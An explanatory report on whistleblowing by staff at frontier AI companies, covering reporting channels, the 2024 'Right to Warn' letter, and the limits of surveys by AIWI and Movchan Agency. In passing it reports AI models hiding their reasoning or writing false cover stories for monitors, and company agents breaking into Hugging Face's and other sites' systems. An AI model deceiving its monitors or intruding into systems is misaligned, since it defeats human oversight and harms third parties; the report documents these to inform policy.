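# Whistleblowing in Frontier AI Companies: What Staff Say They Need Before Reporting Safety Concerns

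## Reporting a safety concern from inside an AI company

Frontier AI companies are the few that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Their staff train and test these models before the public can use them, and some have come to think that their employers take serious risks. Whistleblowing is the disclosure of wrongdoing or danger by a current or former employee or contractor with inside knowledge of the company to someone who may be able to act on it.

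### Whistleblowing and its recipients

In 1985, Janet Near and Marcia Miceli defined whistleblowing as the disclosure by past or present members of an organisation of "illegal, immoral, or illegitimate practices under the control of their employers" to someone able to do something about them. *The Sound of Silence*, a literature review on the website of Canada's federal integrity commissioner, calls this perhaps the most frequently used definition. It excludes complaints to a friend who has no power to act. It also covers practices that are legal but immoral or illegitimate, which matters a good deal for AI.

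Staff can report a safety concern to their employer, a government body or the public, according to *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025), a policy paper from groups that campaign for or support AI whistleblowers.

Outsiders tend to hear about reports to the employer only when something goes wrong. Tomek Korbak, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, says he spent months warning colleagues that the company was losing the ability to monitor the reasoning of its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own). The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that his account became public in October 2026, after OpenAI dismissed him. He believes he was dismissed because of the warnings, but OpenAI denies this.

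The best-known case of AI company staff reporting to government is a July 2024 complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the laws that protect investors. OpenAI employees alleged that the company required staff to get its consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. Wilson and colleagues point out that the choice of agency reflects the options available to staff, who had to bring their worries about AI to a regulator of financial markets.

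People who report a concern publicly usually go to the press. In November 2026, more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI spoke to the news site Axios about the companies' unreleased models. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely.

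A manager, a hotline, the legal team and the board are all internal channels, because the company runs them or they work on its behalf. A regulator or a journalist is an external channel. Sorting recipients into internal, government and public groups is coarse, however. Wilson and colleagues count everyone outside the company and the relevant government bodies as public, so a confidential talk with an independent safety organisation is grouped with a newspaper story, although the two are very different for the insider and the company. The public group also includes most versions of a dedicated external channel, which someone outside government builds to receive AI safety concerns, with the technical knowledge, confidentiality and procedures this requires.

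### What only insiders see

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) observe in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that most of what outsiders know about how AI developers work comes from what the developers chose or were required to disclose. A company tests a model for dangerous abilities during development and decides which results to publish. If a model misbehaves in training, the record is in the company's own logs. The company also decides in internal meetings whether to launch the model. Bullock and Arnold (2025) add in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that often the only people able to recognise a model's risks are those who helped to make it.

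In the Axios interviews, researchers told Mills that the most advanced internal models had sometimes hidden their reasoning altogether or written a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. People outside the companies can't check this because they don't have the models. That makes insiders valuable, but it also means the reader has to take the word of unnamed sources.

Launch decisions are also hard to see from outside the company. A senior safety executive at OpenAI objected to a product launch she considered risky and raised concerns about child safety. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) discusses her case because OpenAI dismissed her within weeks, in January 2026. The company says her objections were not the reason. If she had stayed, the public might never have learned that anyone objected.

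Outsiders sometimes discover safety failures on their own. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI disclosed its part only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026), lists further incidents involving a German-language wiki, an Australian Medicare site and websites of US government agencies. OpenAI kept at least one incident quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it. The three writers support AI whistleblowers and are arguing a case, so their choice of incidents is not neutral. Still, outsiders could notice each of these incidents because the agents reached other people's computers. When a failure stays inside the company, only staff can witness it.

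Information could also come from sources other than insiders. Bullock and Arnold list safety evaluations before release, third-party audits, registration requirements and the reporting of harmful incidents. They note that the United States had mostly not made these mandatory as of mid-2025. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks, share their assessments of catastrophic risk and create mechanisms for reporting critical safety incidents, according to *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a summary by the law firm Goodwin.

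Such duties make outsiders less dependent on insiders for information, but they don't end that dependence, because the company still writes the documents and an insider may be the only person in a position to notice that one is wrong. Even in securities trading, where regulators have far stronger powers to demand information, the SEC has paid more than $2.2 billion to over 444 whistleblowers since 2012, by Bullock and Arnold's count.

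### Dangerous but legal

Staff at AI companies often have to wonder whether they have anything to report, because much of what worries them breaks no law. By contrast, an accountant who finds invented revenue in the books knows that it is illegal, and an engineer who finds her plant emptying solvent into a river can usually look up the limit. Both may be afraid to report what they found, but they know there is something to report.

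Bullock and Arnold use a hypothetical to show how dangerous a company's conduct can be without clearly breaking the law. A company trains a model that outperforms its competitors. A routine internal evaluation then finds that a user who bypasses the model's safeguards could have it plan and carry out cyberattacks severe enough to cripple critical infrastructure and cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. Under pressure to release, the company adds protections that its own employees think are easy to defeat, otherwise ignores the danger, and publicly misstates the test results. Bullock and Arnold argue that an enterprising prosecutor might win a conviction after a disaster, since some US criminal laws are very broad, but that before one it is highly uncertain whether any of this is illegal. They doubted that an employee fired for confidentially reporting it to a government agency would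 have any legal recourse. They wrote before California passed its law, so the example is now a little less stark, at least in that state.

Bullock and Arnold expect AI to develop faster than the law, as file sharing did. When the file-sharing service Napster began in 1999, nobody could say with confidence whether it was legal. By the time courts settled the question, new sites with slightly different technology had replaced it.

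People also disagree about what counts as dangerous. Bommasani and colleagues say that experts disagree on how probable the severe harms are, and so do industry leaders. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in September 2026 that companies slow the development of frontier AI. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia supplies most of the chips for training these models, called Amodei's concerns a "distraction", according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, though he also said that the labs should shut down if the experiments had become unsafe. Some of the insiders who spoke to Mills thought that researchers could still solve the problem of controlling the most advanced models, while others wanted companies to stop training new ones entirely.

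An AI safety report usually combines fact (the model got out of its test environment on such a date) with forecast (so the next model will be impossible to contain). The recipient can check the fact against logs, but the forecast calls for judgement, and two competent recipients may judge it differently. David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches at OpenAI, resigned and wrote in *The Atlantic* in October 2026 that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough". Financial Express' *Not nearly careful enough* reports OpenAI's answer that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Both sides may well be sincere, and there is no agreed measure of "careful enough" to settle the matter. Critics of the gravest warnings similarly call them unscientific because nobody can verify or disprove them.

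### A skipped test

Suppose an AI company publishes a safety policy promising to run certain tests before it releases any new model. A competitor launches early, so the company rushes to release its own model and skips the tests. If one of its evaluators tells someone outside the company, is she a whistleblower?

The evaluator's report may not count as whistleblowing under a narrow definition that requires illegality. Bommasani and colleagues use a nearly identical case, a release that ignores the protocol in the company's own safety policy, as an example of conduct that may clearly pose a risk without breaking any existing law. The evaluator could instead argue under securities law that the company misled its investors about safety. Wilson and colleagues report that OpenAI staff took this route in 2024, but they also note that a company that had promised nothing would have misled nobody,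 however dangerous its model.

Under California's act, an evaluator whose company skipped tests it had promised to run may have a legal violation to point to. The act's official digest, on the CalMatters page for the bill, says that a large frontier developer must "write, implement" and publish a safety framework. If that framework included the promised tests, skipping them looks like a failure to implement it. The evaluator may not have a violation to point to if the company made the promise only in a blog post or an interview.

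A broad definition that asks about danger seems friendlier to her, but it is less help than one would expect. She does not know that the model is dangerous. The tests were the means of finding out, and nobody ran them. The federal bill now before Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific" danger, and Bullock and Arnold think that fears of highly speculative future harm would probably fall outside it. The company could say that an untested model is no specific danger at all. (The bill was still pending in November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).)

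The broken commitment settles her case. Wilson and colleagues want the law to protect staff who tell the government about breaches of a company's public commitments, as well as about illegal acts and significant risks to the public. Under that rule, she needs to show only what the company promised and what it did, both of which are matters of record. She doesn't have to show how dangerous the model is. The rule has the same weakness as the securities route. It constrains the companies that promise the most, and a company can avoid it by promising little or by keeping its promises vague. The commitment test would therefore work better alongside a danger test than in place of one.

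The evaluator fairly clearly counts as a whistleblower in ordinary usage and under Near and Miceli's definition, which covers "illegitimate" practices. But she knows that her employer's lawyers may use the narrow definition.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

Thirteen current and former employees of AI companies brought this problem to public attention in an open letter on June 4, 2024, weeks after OpenAI had apologised for exit agreements under which departing employees could lose their shares if they spoke out. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2024) described risks ranging from entrenched inequality and misinformation to a loss of control over AI systems that could end in human extinction. They argued that AI companies know a great deal about these risks but have only weak obligations to share that information with governments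 and none to share it with civil society, and that they have financial reasons to avoid oversight.

Eleven of the letter's thirteen signers worked or had worked at OpenAI. The other two were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who was still there and had earlier worked at Anthropic. Seven people gave their names and six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Nanda was the only current employee to sign openly. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

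The signers asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. No agreement that forbids criticism of the company over risks (a non-disparagement agreement), and no retaliation for such criticism through an employee's vested economic benefits, such as shares that he or she has already earned.
2. A "verifiably anonymous" process through which current and former staff can raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation. Anonymous is a stronger word than confidential: the recipient of an anonymous report does not know who sent it, while the recipient of a confidential one knows and keeps it secret.
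3. A culture of open criticism, in which staff may raise concerns with the same recipients and with the public, so long as they protect trade secrets.
4. No retaliation against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The signers made these requests because, they wrote, broad confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with their own employers, who might be the ones neglecting the risks. Most whistleblower law helps people who report illegal conduct, and no regulation yet covered many of the dangers that worried the signers. A court might refuse to enforce such an agreement against a genuine whistleblower, as Bullock and Arnold note, but the threat of a lawsuit can silence someone who would have won it.

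Publishing confidential information is the most contentious of the four requests, and it goes further than the main legislative proposals. The federal bill would protect reports made inside the company or to government officials, but not disclosures to the media or watchdog groups. Even Wilson and colleagues, who want strong protection, would let staff share trade secrets only with oversight bodies. Publication would also expose the information to competitors and attackers, and nobody can undo it. The signers partly concede this objection. They accept that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process once one exists, but they want the freedom to go public until then. This gives companies that want fewer leaks a reason to create such a process.

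The letter is evidence that some well-placed people felt they had nowhere to take their concerns, and it describes in detail what they wanted instead. But its thirteen signatories chose to sign, were a tiny part of the workforce, and came almost entirely from one company, so the letter cannot show how many of their colleagues agreed.

An evaluator who knows about skipped tests first has to work out whether to report them, and to whom. She also needs reason to think the company will act, because reporting can harm her just as much when nothing comes of it. She wants to keep her job, her shares and her place on interesting projects, and to know whether she would have legal protection if she lost them. Whether a dedicated external channel would meet any of these needs is a separate question, and much of the evidence on it comes from organisations that run or campaign for outside support.

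## The surveys of AI company staff and how far they can be trusted

Two surveys have asked staff at frontier AI companies about reporting safety concerns. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), formerly OAISIS, ran both. AIWI is a Berlin nonprofit that supports insiders with concerns, and its advice service, Third Opinion, lets them question independent experts anonymously. A third survey, by the firm Movchan Agency, asked "AI workers" whether they had kept quiet about problems, but it is unclear whether any of them work at a frontier company.

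### AIWI's 2025 survey

AIWI's first survey became public in June 2025, when Wilson and colleagues quoted three anonymous answers from it in a paper arguing for a federal whistleblower law. They promised that AIWI would publish a fuller analysis "in the coming months", but no full report seems to have appeared by late November 2026. Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, was one of the paper's five authors.

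Most of what outsiders know about the survey's design comes from The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, a podcast interview that Koch gave in August 2025. AIWI made a separate survey link for each company and shared the links through its network, sometimes by approaching people directly. It collected no names or contact details. It later added a public call for responses. The survey was still open when Koch discussed its findings, and he invited listeners at frontier companies to fill it in.

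Among the several percentages Koch gave, the main ones were that 55% of respondents did not know about an internal policy that their company claimed to have, "over 90%" could not name a whistleblower support organisation, and 100% had little or no confidence that the government would understand or act on a report. Koch gave no sample size, and as few as eleven respondents could have produced these figures, since six out of eleven is 55% and ten out of eleven is 91%.

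The real number may be many times larger, but readers can't tell, and it greatly affects how much the unanimous result shows. If AIWI had picked eleven people at random and all of them agreed, close to a quarter of all staff could still disagree, whereas with 200 people the dissenters would probably be less than 2%.

Koch gave a head count only for the conversations AIWI held before launching its services. When the host, Nathan Labenz, spoke of a hundred insiders, Koch corrected him, saying AIWI had talked to 170 governance researchers and "some insiders".

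Koch did not break the results down by company either, so the respondents could be as concentrated in one company as the signers of the "Right to Warn" letter, who came almost entirely from OpenAI. He said staff at one organisation were unsure whether they were allowed to take a concern to the board, but he declined to name the organisation.

The survey's quotations also need care. One respondent expected "subtle, indirect consequences" from using the official channels. Wilson and colleagues print the remark as a survey answer, and so does AIWI's *AI Companies*, the web page of a campaign to make companies publish their whistleblowing policies. *Call on AI companies*, AIWI's Effective Altruism Forum post about the same campaign, lists it among findings from interviews and conversations with insiders. Koch read out nearly the same words on the podcast and described them as "rephrased". Rephrasing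 is a sensible way to stop a manager from recognising someone's writing, but a reader who meets the remark in all four places could easily mistake what is probably one person's view for that of several people.

The numbers also change between sources. The forum post says that every insider AIWI had spoken to supported publishing the policies. The podcast's show notes, which an AI tool wrote, give this as "100% of surveyed insiders". Both may be true, but nobody outside AIWI can check without the survey report.

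Finally, the survey is now quite old. In August 2025, OpenAI was the only large AI company that had published its whistleblowing policy, and California had not yet passed Senate Bill 53. Staff may know more today, but they may also be more afraid because OpenAI has dismissed several safety staff since then.

### AIWI's 2026 survey with Coventry University

AIWI's second survey was open in June 2026, and its design is better documented. AIWI invited any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta to take part. It didn't mention contractors or former staff in the invitation, although they are insiders too, and former staff may feel freer to talk.

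The core survey takes about five minutes, and an optional extension takes another ten. The questions cover the concerns staff could raise, what stops them from speaking up, how they or others evaluate a concern, and which channels exist. Respondents can skip any question, including the one about their employer. Anyone who would rather talk can book an interview, and AIWI explains how to do so under an email alias.

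AIWI developed the survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved its structure and questions. This is an improvement on the first survey, but an ethics board mainly protects participants, and its approval doesn't make them representative of their colleagues.

AIWI says it will publish a report, but none seems to have appeared by late November 2026. This is not unusual for a survey that was still collecting answers in June. For now, the survey provides no evidence about what staff think.

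### Movchan Agency's survey of "AI workers"

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026), published on the technology site Tech.co, reported that 82% of AI workers had stayed silent on safety concerns in internal meetings. The figure comes from a study by Movchan Agency. Of the surveys, this one has the most quotable figure but provides the least information about frontier companies.

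Movchan's question was broader than the headline. It covered keeping a safety, capability or accuracy concern to oneself in a meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky. The 82% would include an engineer who said nothing when a sales demo exaggerated what the product could do, as well as someone who kept quiet about a model's ability to help build a weapon. The result doesn't show how many people were in the second position.

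It is also unclear who answered. "AI workers" could mean researchers at Anthropic or developers at a start-up that builds a customer service bot on someone else's model. Some respondents said they feared losing equity, which suggests they held shares or expected to, but start-ups also give shares to staff. Mousicos does not report how many people took part, how Movchan found them or whether anyone checked where they worked. Until those details are clear, the survey is weak evidence about AI workers in general and hardly any evidence about the staff of frontier companies.

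### Surveys of other groups

A few larger or more careful surveys cover nearby subjects, but they can't simply replace the missing data. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* surveyed nearly 4,000 AI researchers and found that most worried about everyday misuse rather than catastrophe. Frontier staff may see things differently from AI researchers in general. Roy Bahat, an investor quoted in The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), said that researchers inside the labs who prided themselves on being even-handed were now "sounding terrified". That is one man's impression, but it is a reason not to assume that the two groups would give the same answers.

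The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) covers whistleblowing at frontier companies, but the companies filled in the questionnaire themselves. OpenAI pointed to its published policy, Google to its code of conduct, and Anthropic said at the time that its policy existed but was not public. One company preferred not to answer. A questionnaire like this can establish that a policy exists, but not whether employees have heard of it.

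Mills got closer to the right people in her Axios interviews, and unlike Koch she says roughly how many she spoke to. But reporters and people with something to tell seek each other out, so her interviews are good evidence that the alarm exists but poor evidence of how common it is.

### Why frontier staff are hard to survey

If a friend sent the evaluator who knows about the skipped tests a link to an AIWI survey, she might have an opinion on every question and still have reasons not to answer. Saying that she works on evaluations at a particular company and joined last year may narrow the possible respondents to three or four people. One former insider told AIWI that managers automatically found out when someone took part in training on internal whistleblowing. An employee who believes that will also be wary of a questionnaire from a whistleblower support group.

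Some employees may also never receive the survey link. To draw a random sample, researchers need a list of everyone who could be chosen, called a sampling frame. The companies have such lists in their staff directories, but outsiders don't. Even the size of the group can only be guessed at. Koch estimated that a few thousand people worldwide are placed to see the most serious problems, with many more at the edges, such as those at suppliers and outside testing firms. Nobody can calculate a response rate, because nobody knows how many people saw the link.

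Without a list, AIWI has to rely on people passing the link along, and they are likely to pass it to colleagues who share their worries. The Irish Times reported in September 2026 that staff at several AI companies were meeting in encrypted chats and at private dinners to discuss the risks and organise. A survey link would spread quickly through such a group. It would take much longer to reach staff outside it who think the risks are overblown, and they would have less reason to click on it.

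In Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, published in December 2025, Koch said that an AI company had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter, a formal demand to stop an activity or face legal action. The letter concerned AIWI's campaign for companies to publish details of their whistleblowing systems. According to Transformer, the campaign involved asking the company's employees whether they supported such systems. Koch said AIWI had offered to help the company both before and after the campaign's launch, and that he was comfortable with AIWI's legal position.

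Koch did not name the company because AIWI was still trying to work with it in private. His account is therefore the only source for the story, and the company has not had occasion to give its side. The letter was also about the campaign, and Koch did not say that it mentioned the survey. Even so, if employees heard that their company had threatened AIWI, they would probably be less willing to answer AIWI's questions than staff elsewhere. The survey would then underrepresent the staff who had most reason to be nervous.

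### The sponsor's stake

AIWI supports AI whistleblowers and campaigns for laws and company policies that would protect them. Koch joined Sayidali and others in urging Congress in August 2026 to strengthen the protections in the bills before it. A survey finding that staff don't know where to turn would support the case for AIWI's services, its campaign and continued donations. Labenz, who interviewed Koch about the results, told his listeners that he donates to AIWI and helps it raise funds.

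Coventry's involvement makes the second survey more credible, but Coventry is not a neutral party. *AI Whistleblowers* (2026), by three Coventry University researchers, calls whistleblowers "regulators of last resort" and argues for safer reporting channels and financial rewards. One of them, Dimitrios Kafteranis, is also a partner in AIWI's campaign on company policies.

None of this suggests that anyone made up answers. A stake in the results more often affects the choice of questions and of which answers to release first. Some researchers raised a similar worry about a survey of AI researchers by the group AI Impacts, suggesting that the funders' concern with existential risk might have influenced how the questions were framed, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The framing of AIWI's first survey is hard to judge because the public has seen some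 answers but not the questionnaire.

AIWI does have one strong reason to want accurate results. It says it will use the 2026 findings for its own strategy, and if it misjudges what insiders need, it will build services that nobody uses. That reason applies more to the data AIWI collects than to the few figures it chooses to quote in a campaign.

### Anonymity against verification

Respondents to a survey about whistleblowing need to trust that nobody will find out who they are, but readers need evidence that the respondents are who they say they are. These needs conflict because the simplest proof of employment is a message from a work email address, and the company runs the email system and can see who writes to whom. Labenz remarked to Koch that people may not want to use their work email to confirm that they are taking a survey about whistleblowing.

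An open link, by contrast, lets anyone who has it answer, including a journalist, an activist or a member of the company's communications staff. If the survey stores no cookies or IP addresses, one person can also answer repeatedly and be hard to catch.

AIWI tries to manage this with four checks in the 2026 survey. It recruits through particular entry points, which give it a first idea of who is answering and where they work. It watches for odd patterns in how people move through the questionnaire. It includes trivial questions that only someone inside these organisations could answer. After the survey closes, it looks for contradictory answers and removes those that suggest bad faith.

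These checks would probably stop a bored stranger, but a recently departed employee or anyone with a talkative friend at the company could pass the trivia questions. Since every question is optional, a genuine but cautious respondent might skip the ones that would prove she is genuine. Removing contradictory answers also takes judgement, because the survey needs to hear from employees who are confused about their company's reporting policy, and they may well contradict themselves.

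The checks also reduce respondents' anonymity somewhat. AIWI promises "no metadata collection" on its page, but further down it says that it monitors metadata (information about a response other than the answers, such as how long it took) on how people complete the survey. Both statements may be defensible if the monitoring stores nothing that could identify a person, but an AI researcher who reads the page closely might reasonably decide not to take the survey. A respondent who declines to name her employer also still reveals it if she opens the survey through a link made for one company, as in the 2025 survey.

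A better compromise would split the work between two parties. A university could check that someone works at a frontier company, perhaps in a video call or by looking at a payslip, and then give them a single-use code to enter in a survey run by a separate organisation. The university would know who took part, but only the survey organisation would see the answers, and it wouldn't have the names. Participation would therefore be confidential and the answers anonymous, provided that the two never compared their records. The code would also stop people from answering twice. However, participants would have to show their face or payslip to a stranger, and some of the people with the most to say would refuse.

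Publishing the number of respondents, however, would take away almost no anonymity. GovAI's *New Survey*, which asked experts how the leading AI developers should manage safety, listed the number of people who answered each item next to the results. AIWI could do the same, combining the results for companies with only a few respondents. It could also release the questionnaire. These steps would answer several of the doubts about the 2025 survey without exposing anyone.

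### Sixty answers from a thousand staff

Suppose an AI company has 1,000 staff and 60 of them answer a survey. Of these, 36 say they don't know how to report a safety concern. What can we conclude from this about the whole company?

If researchers had picked the 60 at random, and everyone they picked had answered, then 60% would be a good estimate. The usual formula for the margin of error gives

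1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 60) ≈ 0.12,

or about 12 percentage points either way. The true share would probably lie between 48% and 72%. (The factor 1.96 sets the width of the range so that it would catch the true share in about 95 out of 100 such samples.)

But suppose the 60 chose themselves by clicking on a link a colleague had sent them, and the other 940 didn't respond. The answers are then compatible with any share of staff not knowing the reporting route from 3.6% (36 people), if all of the 940 know it, to 97.6% (976 people), if none of them do.

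Nonresponse bias is the error that arises when people who answer a survey differ from those who don't. Its size is the share of people who didn't answer multiplied by the gap between the two groups. If 60% of respondents don't know the reporting route, compared with 40% of nonrespondents, the gap is 20 points. With 94% of staff not responding, the bias would be nearly 19 points, and the survey would show 60% when the true figure was about 41%.

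Collecting more answers narrows the range slowly. If 120 people volunteered and the same 60% were unaware, the possible range would still run from 7.2% to 95.2%. Narrowing it to 20 points (48% to 68%) would require answers from 800 of the 1,000 staff. No outside survey of AI company staff is likely to come near that response rate.

The extremes are worst cases. It would be odd if the 36 respondents who didn't know the route were the only such staff in the company. It is more realistic to assume a moderate difference in willingness to answer. If staff who don't know the route are twice as likely to answer as those who do, the true share is 43%. If they are half as likely, it is 75%. If both assumptions are plausible, the survey's 60% is consistent with a true share anywhere between those two figures. That range is still useful, but it depends on a judgement about the people who didn't answer,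 which can't be made from the survey alone.

Nor does the bias have to run in the same direction for every question. People in AIWI's network have probably thought about whistleblowing more than most of their colleagues. If even they don't know the reporting routes, the rest of the company may know them less well still, so the survey would understate the problem. This makes the low awareness in the 2025 survey somewhat more believable than the missing sample size would suggest. (It is a little odd that over 90% of people answering a survey by a whistleblower support organisation could not name one, but the wording of the question may explain it.)

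The direction of the bias is harder to judge for questions about fear. The results could overstate how common fear is, because people who have had a bad experience with management have a reason to answer, or understate it, because people who are truly frightened may not respond. There is no good way to know which effect is larger. For questions about support for a dedicated external channel, the bias most likely favours the sponsor, because people who dislike the idea of outside reporting have little reason to spend fifteen minutes helping an organisation that promotes it.

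### What the surveys can still show

Showing that a problem exists takes far less evidence than showing how common it is. In the invented company, if the 36 answers are honest and come from real employees, at least 36 people there don't know how to report a safety concern. Nonresponse bias can't reduce that number. If the company had claimed that all its staff knew how to report, one honest answer would disprove it. Even one employee not knowing would matter if that employee were the only person who had noticed a dangerous test result.

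The written answers are also useful, even if the people who gave them are not representative, because they can reveal specific obstacles to reporting. One respondent whom Wilson and colleagues quote believed that going to the government would have broken the confidentiality agreements he or she had signed. Lawyers can check the agreements to see whether this is correct. If it isn't, the company could correct the belief with a single email to all staff.

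The surveys can't show what most staff at frontier AI companies think, and they can't be used to rank the companies. Even once AIWI publishes both the 2025 and 2026 results, comparing them won't show whether things have improved unless AIWI recruited people in much the same way and asked the same questions each time.

The companies are in the best position to find out how common these problems are. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI models, calls surveys "cheap, broad, and straightforward to run inside major AI companies". It was referring to surveys about how much staff use AI in their work, which people will answer more freely than questions about whether they trust their boss. But a company could still give an outside research group its staff list, let the group draw a random sample, and agree never to see the individual answers. AIWI asks companies to publish evidence,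 such as anonymous survey results, of whether their staff know, understand and trust the reporting system. When it launched that campaign in 2025, none of the major AI companies published such evidence.

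## How willing staff are to raise concerns

An employee with a safety concern can speak up in a meeting, file a formal report inside the company, go to an outside body such as a regulator, or go public. These acts carry different risks, though people tend to call all of them "willingness to raise concerns". An evaluator who knows that tests were skipped could ask for the results at the launch meeting and may face nothing worse than an awkward silence. A formal report creates a record of her concern, perhaps with her name on it. If she goes to a regulator, her managers may start to see her as an opponent, and she can't take back what she tells a journalist.

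Staff members' willingness to raise concerns in one way is weak evidence of their willingness to do so in another. A shy person may say nothing in meetings but write a careful report, and someone who argues with their boss every week may never consider calling a regulator.

### Speaking up in a meeting

The main survey evidence comes from Movchan Agency, which polled "AI workers", who may or may not work at frontier companies. According to Mousicos, 82% said they had stayed quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking up felt professionally risky, and 54% said they had done so more than once.

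It is tempting to conclude that 82% of AI staff would keep a serious danger to themselves. But the question was whether people had ever stayed quiet, and even someone who nearly always speaks up will have let something pass at some point. Suppose an employee has had a concern in 50 meetings and has a 1 in 30 chance of staying quiet in each of them. The chance that she has stayed quiet at least once is

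1 − (29/30)^50 ≈ 0.82,

or 82%. The chance that she has done so more than once is about 50%, which is not far from Movchan's 54%. A workforce of fairly outspoken people could therefore produce almost the same results as the survey. But if staff had only four concerns each and kept quiet about a third of them, around 80% would also have stayed quiet at least once. To tell these workforces apart, Movchan would have to ask how often people had spoken up as well.

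Some of the concerns that staff kept to themselves were probably about marketing, since nearly a quarter of respondents thought their company overstated what its AI could do. People seem more willing to report serious matters. *Intention without action?* (Oelrich, 2021), a study of employees in three countries, cites earlier research that found people were more likely to report wrongdoing when it was more serious. But a serious danger can also be harder to raise than a small one, because raising it may put a launch and a great deal of money at risk.

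Someone who stays silent in a meeting may still tell their manager afterward. The 82% figure is evidence that many AI workers sometimes find it risky to speak up even in a meeting, but it can't show what they would do about a model they thought was dangerous.

### Reporting inside the company

AIWI has not published a figure for how many frontier staff would file an internal report. The closest evidence is Koch's comment on The Cognitive Revolution that the "vast majority" of the people AIWI had talked to think about raising a concern internally first, and that going to a regulator is a much larger step. It indicates which route people would try first, but not how many would report a concern at all.

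AIWI backs up the remark with data from the SEC. Three-quarters of the people who received awards from the SEC's whistleblower program had first tried to address the problem inside their organisations, according to *Call on AI companies*, and AIWI expects the same of AI staff. (Koch put it on the podcast as more than 70% of the people who end up going to the SEC, which is a much larger group than those who receive awards.)

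The data cover only people who eventually reported outside their company. They leave out staff who reported a problem internally and saw it fixed, and staff who noticed a problem and told nobody. To find out how many staff report internally, a study would need to ask people who noticed a problem what they did next.

The SEC data also seem to count any attempt to address the problem internally, from talking to a supervisor to filing a formal complaint. Informal and formal reports can be hard to tell apart. Labenz, the podcast's host, tested GPT-4 for OpenAI and came to think that the testing project was inadequate and the early safety measures ineffective. He first consulted friends in the AI safety community and then took his concerns to OpenAI's board. He says OpenAI dismissed him from the testing program for it. Although he went to the board, he doesn't describe filing anything like a formal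 complaint.

Staff also raise concerns with their employers collectively. In September 2026, some AI workers urged their top executives to pause development until the technology had proper safeguards, according to six people who spoke to The New York Times (republished in The Irish Times). These appeals were internal, but they were about the companies' general direction, which the executives already knew. In an internal report, staff usually tell managers something the managers don't know or would rather not have in writing.

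### Going to an outside body

Evidence is scarcest on reports to regulators and other outside bodies. OpenAI employees' 2024 complaint to the SEC shows that some staff will take this step, but one complaint can't show how many would. Regulators generally keep tips confidential, so such reports could be common without the public knowing.

AIWI's second survey may not answer the question either. Judging by the topics AIWI lists in its invitation, the report could describe the obstacles well without estimating how many staff would go to a regulator.

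### Going public

Outsiders can see far more of what staff do in public than in private, and there was a lot of public activity in 2026. In July, the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* launched with over 1,100 signatories. The 2024 "Right to Warn" letter had thirteen, six of them anonymous.

The increase in signatories may overstate how much more willing staff had become to raise concerns. The total doesn't show how many signatories worked at frontier companies, and signing was probably safer than in 2024. *Anthropic's AI Went on a Hacking RAMPAGE, Leopold's Fund CRASH* (Shapira, 2026), the notes to a July 31 livestream, links to a report that OpenAI and Anthropic had formally backed a plan to slow down AI that writes its own code. If this was the letter's plan, as the timing suggests, their staff could sign knowing that their employers agreed. The Irish Times reported that by September some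 AI workers were joking that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, took a bigger risk when he resigned in September and explained why in a post on X that has had over 115 million views. He left after four months, and the company's shares begin to vest after six, so he received none, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. He kept his shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. Giving up the Anthropic shares is good evidence that he meant what he said.

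The headline calls Coxon a whistleblower, but he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners later. He made his alarm public but did not identify anything specific that Anthropic had done wrong.

Anthropic staff discussed Jacob's post in a group chat. One of them wrote that "Jacob took the group chat public" and called it a good thing. Several people at frontier companies then spoke under their own names while keeping their jobs. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could "kill all humans" within a decade at more than 10%. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that AI companies needed to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would kill everyone. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a nonprofit that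 lobbies for AI regulation, told The New York Times that there was now "a bit of a dam break" after people had long been afraid of seeming too alarmist.

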